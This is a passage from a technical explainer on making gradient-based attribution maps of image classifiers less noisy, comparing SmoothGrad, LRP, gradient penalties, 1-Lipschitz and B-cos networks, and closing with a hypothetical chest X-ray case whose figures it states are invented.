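Smoothing only partly avoids the problem, because a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that if the score stays between $-F$ and $F$, the maps for two images differ by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ times the distance between the images. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ cuts this limit to a quarter, but also makes the blurred model less like the original. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that smoothing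 may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. A partial check is to compare the model's predictions with its average predictions over the noisy copies. If they often differ, the map describes a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also keeps the model but replaces the gradient with a different backward pass. It starts with the class score and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. One version, LRP-$\gamma$, gives unit $j$ the relevance

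$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{i} a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ its weight to unit $k$ above, and $w_{jk}^+$ the same weight if positive and zero otherwise. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, which several of LRP's developers co-wrote, presents shattered gradients as one of the main obstacles to explaining deep networks. Its evidence is a test in which a trained VGG-16 network processed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. The review describes LRP as a form of gradient smoothing that needs only one backward pass.

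Suppose a unit with a relevance of 0.01 receives contributions of 1 and $-0.99$, so its activation is also 0.01. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule divides by 0.01 and passes back 1 and $-0.99$. If the negative contribution grows slightly and the unit switches off, both drop to zero, which is the same jump as in the gradient. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule divides by 1.01 and passes back only 0.02 and $-0.01$, so almost nothing changes when the unit switches off.

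The benefit therefore depends on the version of LRP. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that basic LRP reduces to the gradient times the image when all activations are piecewise linear, as in ReLU networks, so it inherits the gradient's noise. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) changes the rule to avoid dividing by small values, except at the skip connections of residual networks, but the total relevance then stays constant from layer to layer only up to a multiplying factor.

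Favouring positive contributions can also hide what the model uses. The standard two-pixel classifier gives the image $(1.5, 0.6)$ a score of 1.02, with the pixels contributing 1.5 and $-0.48$. With $\gamma = 1$, LRP assigns them 1.21 and $-0.19$. The second pixel now looks less than half as important, although the model has not changed.

In the review's tests, LRP produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed form of integrated gradients. Both methods did much better than a random ranking in a removal test without retraining. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which the review attributes to VGG-16's simpler structure.

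### Penalising the input gradient

A penalty on the input gradient changes the model during training but needs no attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimise

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2^2$$

an idea that Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". The penalty shrinks weights that ordinary training never changes, such as those on the black corners of MNIST digits, because a pixel's derivative counts even if the pixel never varies. In the two-pixel problem it also dims the suppressor, much as $\ell_2$ adversarial training does.

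They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and chose penalties that kept at least 97% of the usual validation accuracy. Each training step with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long as normal, compared with about three times for single-step adversarial training. They judged by eye that the penalty made the gradient maps much clearer, while adversarial training helped only slightly. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because they used single-step attacks with a budget of 0.3, and single-step training can collapse.

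They also asked 11 people to label images altered to fool each network. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target digit for 16.4% of the images made with the penalised network and 2.0% of those made with the standard one. The gap was smaller on house numbers, at 46.3% against 40.0%. The penalised network's gradients therefore seem to capture more of the digits' shape, though the study was a small pilot.

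The penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez measures only the gradient's size, so it does not act directly on shattering. Wang and colleagues instead penalise the largest curvature of the loss. For a ReLU network, they use a formula that treats the scores as locally linear. With two classes, their penalty is then $p(1-p)\|d\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $d$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The Ross and Doshi-Velez penalty is $(1-p)^2\|d\|_2^2$. The two differ only in how much they weight each image, and neither includes the jumps at the borders between linear regions. Even so, on CIFAR-10 the curvature penalty protected maps against deliberate manipulation about as well as fixed-budget adversarial training.

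Training can also penalise gradients that point in the wrong direction. In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues train a network to match maps taken from a robust network. This requires an adversarially trained network, so it saves no computation. The new map's appearance is also poor evidence of how the network works, as with maps trained to match experts' gaze.

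### 1-Lipschitz networks

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. An image with a score of 0.8 therefore lies at least 0.8 from the decision boundary, and no attack is needed to establish this. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build such networks from layers that cannot stretch distances. For two classes they minimise

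$$\mathbb{E}_{-}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{+}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. They come from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance. The last term penalises images whose score is on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin $m$ of it.

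If the classes do not overlap and training finds the exact optimum, the nearest boundary point is $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$. The gradient map then shows the minimal-norm perturbation, which takes a search to find in other networks. The gradient is constant along the line from $x$ to that point, because the score changes at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound allows. The gradient may still jump in other directions. For example, $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope switches from $-1$ to 1 at zero.

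Since the gradient's length cannot exceed 1, any weight on an uninformative pixel leaves less for the others. In the two-pixel problem, the transport terms alone lead to the gradient $(1, 0)$. The margin term gives the second pixel some weight again because that improves accuracy.

On ImageNet, the 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 reached 67% accuracy, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training took three to six times as long. Serrurier and colleagues measured fidelity as the correlation between the importance of groups of pixels and the fall in the score when noise replaced them. For plain gradient maps, fidelity rose from 0.004 to 0.24. The rank correlation between maps of nearby images rose from 0.26 to 0.40, so the maps still differed considerably. They also matched the regions people consider important more closely than maps from over 100 other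 networks did.

They also claim that these networks make SmoothGrad unnecessary because the plain and averaged maps are almost the same. Their ImageNet results do not support this. The distance between the two maps was only 14% smaller than in the ordinary network. Fidelity was 0.24 for the plain map and 0.001 for the averaged map, a difference that is hard to explain if the maps are almost the same.

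### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum inside each unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x, w)|^B\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x, w)), \qquad \|w\| = 1$$

A unit can reach its maximum output, $\|x\|$, only if its weights point in the same direction as its input, and a larger exponent $B$ reduces the output more when the directions differ. For the two-pixel image $(1, 0)$, a unit with weights in the direction $(1, -0.8)$ outputs 0.78 at $B = 1$ and 0.61 at $B = 2$, while a unit with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs 1 in both cases. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class and away from patterns that only cancel noise.

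Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, so the whole network computes $W(x)\,x$. The map shows how much each pixel adds to this product. Böhle and colleagues call it a faithful summary of the model, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. But the map leaves out how $W(x)$ depends on the pixels. For example, a single unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$ outputs 0.71, and the map attributes all of it to the first pixel. Setting the second pixel to zero raises the output to 1, so the second pixel was lowering the score even though the map shows its contribution as zero.

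On ImageNet, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.6 percentage points for VGG-11 to a loss of 1.9 for an Inception network. Training and inference took up to 60% longer. Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. The scores were close to perfect, and better than those of every other method they tried on ordinary networks, though this test, like BlockMNIST, is coarse.

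B-cos networks have no max-pooling, which removes one source of fine-grained noise in attribution maps, but strides can still leave grid patterns. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) addresses these artefacts with two anti-aliasing methods. On two public chest X-ray datasets, its maps aligned better with diseased regions than those from Grad-CAM and a related method, and classification remained competitive.

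### The options side by side

The last column follows from how each method works, and few experiments have isolated the causes one by one.

| Option | Model changes? | Computation | Accuracy | Noise it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | No | 50 to 200 passes per map | Unchanged | Fluctuating gradients |
| LRP-$\gamma$ | No | One backward pass per map | Unchanged | Fluctuating gradients, some irrelevant activations |
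| Gradient penalty | Yes | About 2 times the training | At least 97% of normal in small networks | Suppressors, weights that training never changed |
| Adversarial training, ten-step PGD | Yes | About 11 times the training | Usually lower, sometimes by over 10 points | Suppressors, unchanged weights, patterns people cannot see |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Yes | 3 to 6 times the training | 67% instead of 75% on ImageNet | Suppressors, unchanged weights |
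| B-cos network | Yes | Up to 60% more, including in use | Between 0.6 points higher and 1.9 lower on ImageNet | Suppressors, max-pooling noise |

The range for SmoothGrad comes from Nielsen and colleagues. SmoothGrad adds little computation for a few images but a lot for a whole archive.

### A hospital with noisy X-ray maps

Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its gradient maps look like static. The hospital is willing to replace the network. It should still keep the old weights, because only the old network can explain past decisions. It begins with four measurements, for which the figures here are invented:

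1. Add noise as faint as the X-ray detector's own to 400 images and compare the gradients before and after. The mean cosine is 0.92, against 0.15 for unrelated X-rays, so the gradient is steady.
2. Average the signed gradients over 200 noisy copies of each image. The maps hardly change, as one would expect from a steady gradient.
3. Shift each X-ray by a few random pixels and average the absolute maps to look for a grid. The shift is needed because chests, unlike objects in photographs, always fill the same part of the picture. No grid appears.
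4. Fill in the brightest 5% of pixels outside the lungs with values estimated from their surroundings, then run the same network. Accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 88% to 80%. Filling in as many random pixels outside the lungs lowers it only to 87%.

The static is therefore part of how the network works, and a smoother map would hide it. Before retraining, the hospital should train a separate classifier on the area outside the lungs. If that classifier does no better than chance, the pixels are probably suppressors, and adversarial training is a reasonable remedy. If its accuracy reaches 65%, the area contains a clue to the diagnosis, perhaps lettering that one ward adds to its X-rays. The hospital should then remove the clue from the training images, because adversarial training alone could make the network rely on it more. If the cosine in the first measurement had been 0.2 and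 the averaged maps had been clean, the hospital would have had no reason to retrain.

If retraining is justified, Han and colleagues' fixed-budget method with separate batch normalisation is a sensible starting point, because radiologists preferred its maps on chest X-rays. A B-cos network with anti-aliasing is worth training for comparison. Minimal-norm training doesn't require choosing a budget, but there is too little evidence about its maps to rely on it in a clinic.

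The new network should pass these checks before doctors see its maps:

1. **Accuracy.** Test it on recent patients and on patients from another hospital, separately for each type of scanner. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 88% means 20 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with pneumonia. Radiologists should review the images on which the old and new networks disagree.
2. **Sound training.** Run a multi-step attack to make sure that training has not collapsed.
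3. **Dependence on the model and the question.** The map should change when random weights replace the trained ones, and when it explains a different finding, such as an enlarged heart. Nielsen and colleagues show that many methods give nearly the same map whichever class they explain.
4. **Faithfulness.** Deleting the highest-ranked pixels should lower the new network's accuracy more than deleting random ones. In a test copy trained with a planted marker, the map should highlight the marker if removing it changes the prediction.
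5. **Location.** Compare the map with disease outlines drawn by radiologists, separately for correct and incorrect predictions.
6. **Usefulness.** Have doctors diagnose some X-rays with the prediction alone and others with the prediction and the map, and include enough cases that the network gets wrong.

The last check is the hardest to arrange, but the only one that measures whether the map helps patients. The students who rated Bhusal and colleagues' maps, for instance, trusted the less accurate networks more. If doctors accept more wrong predictions when they see the map, the hospital should not show it, even if it passes every other check.
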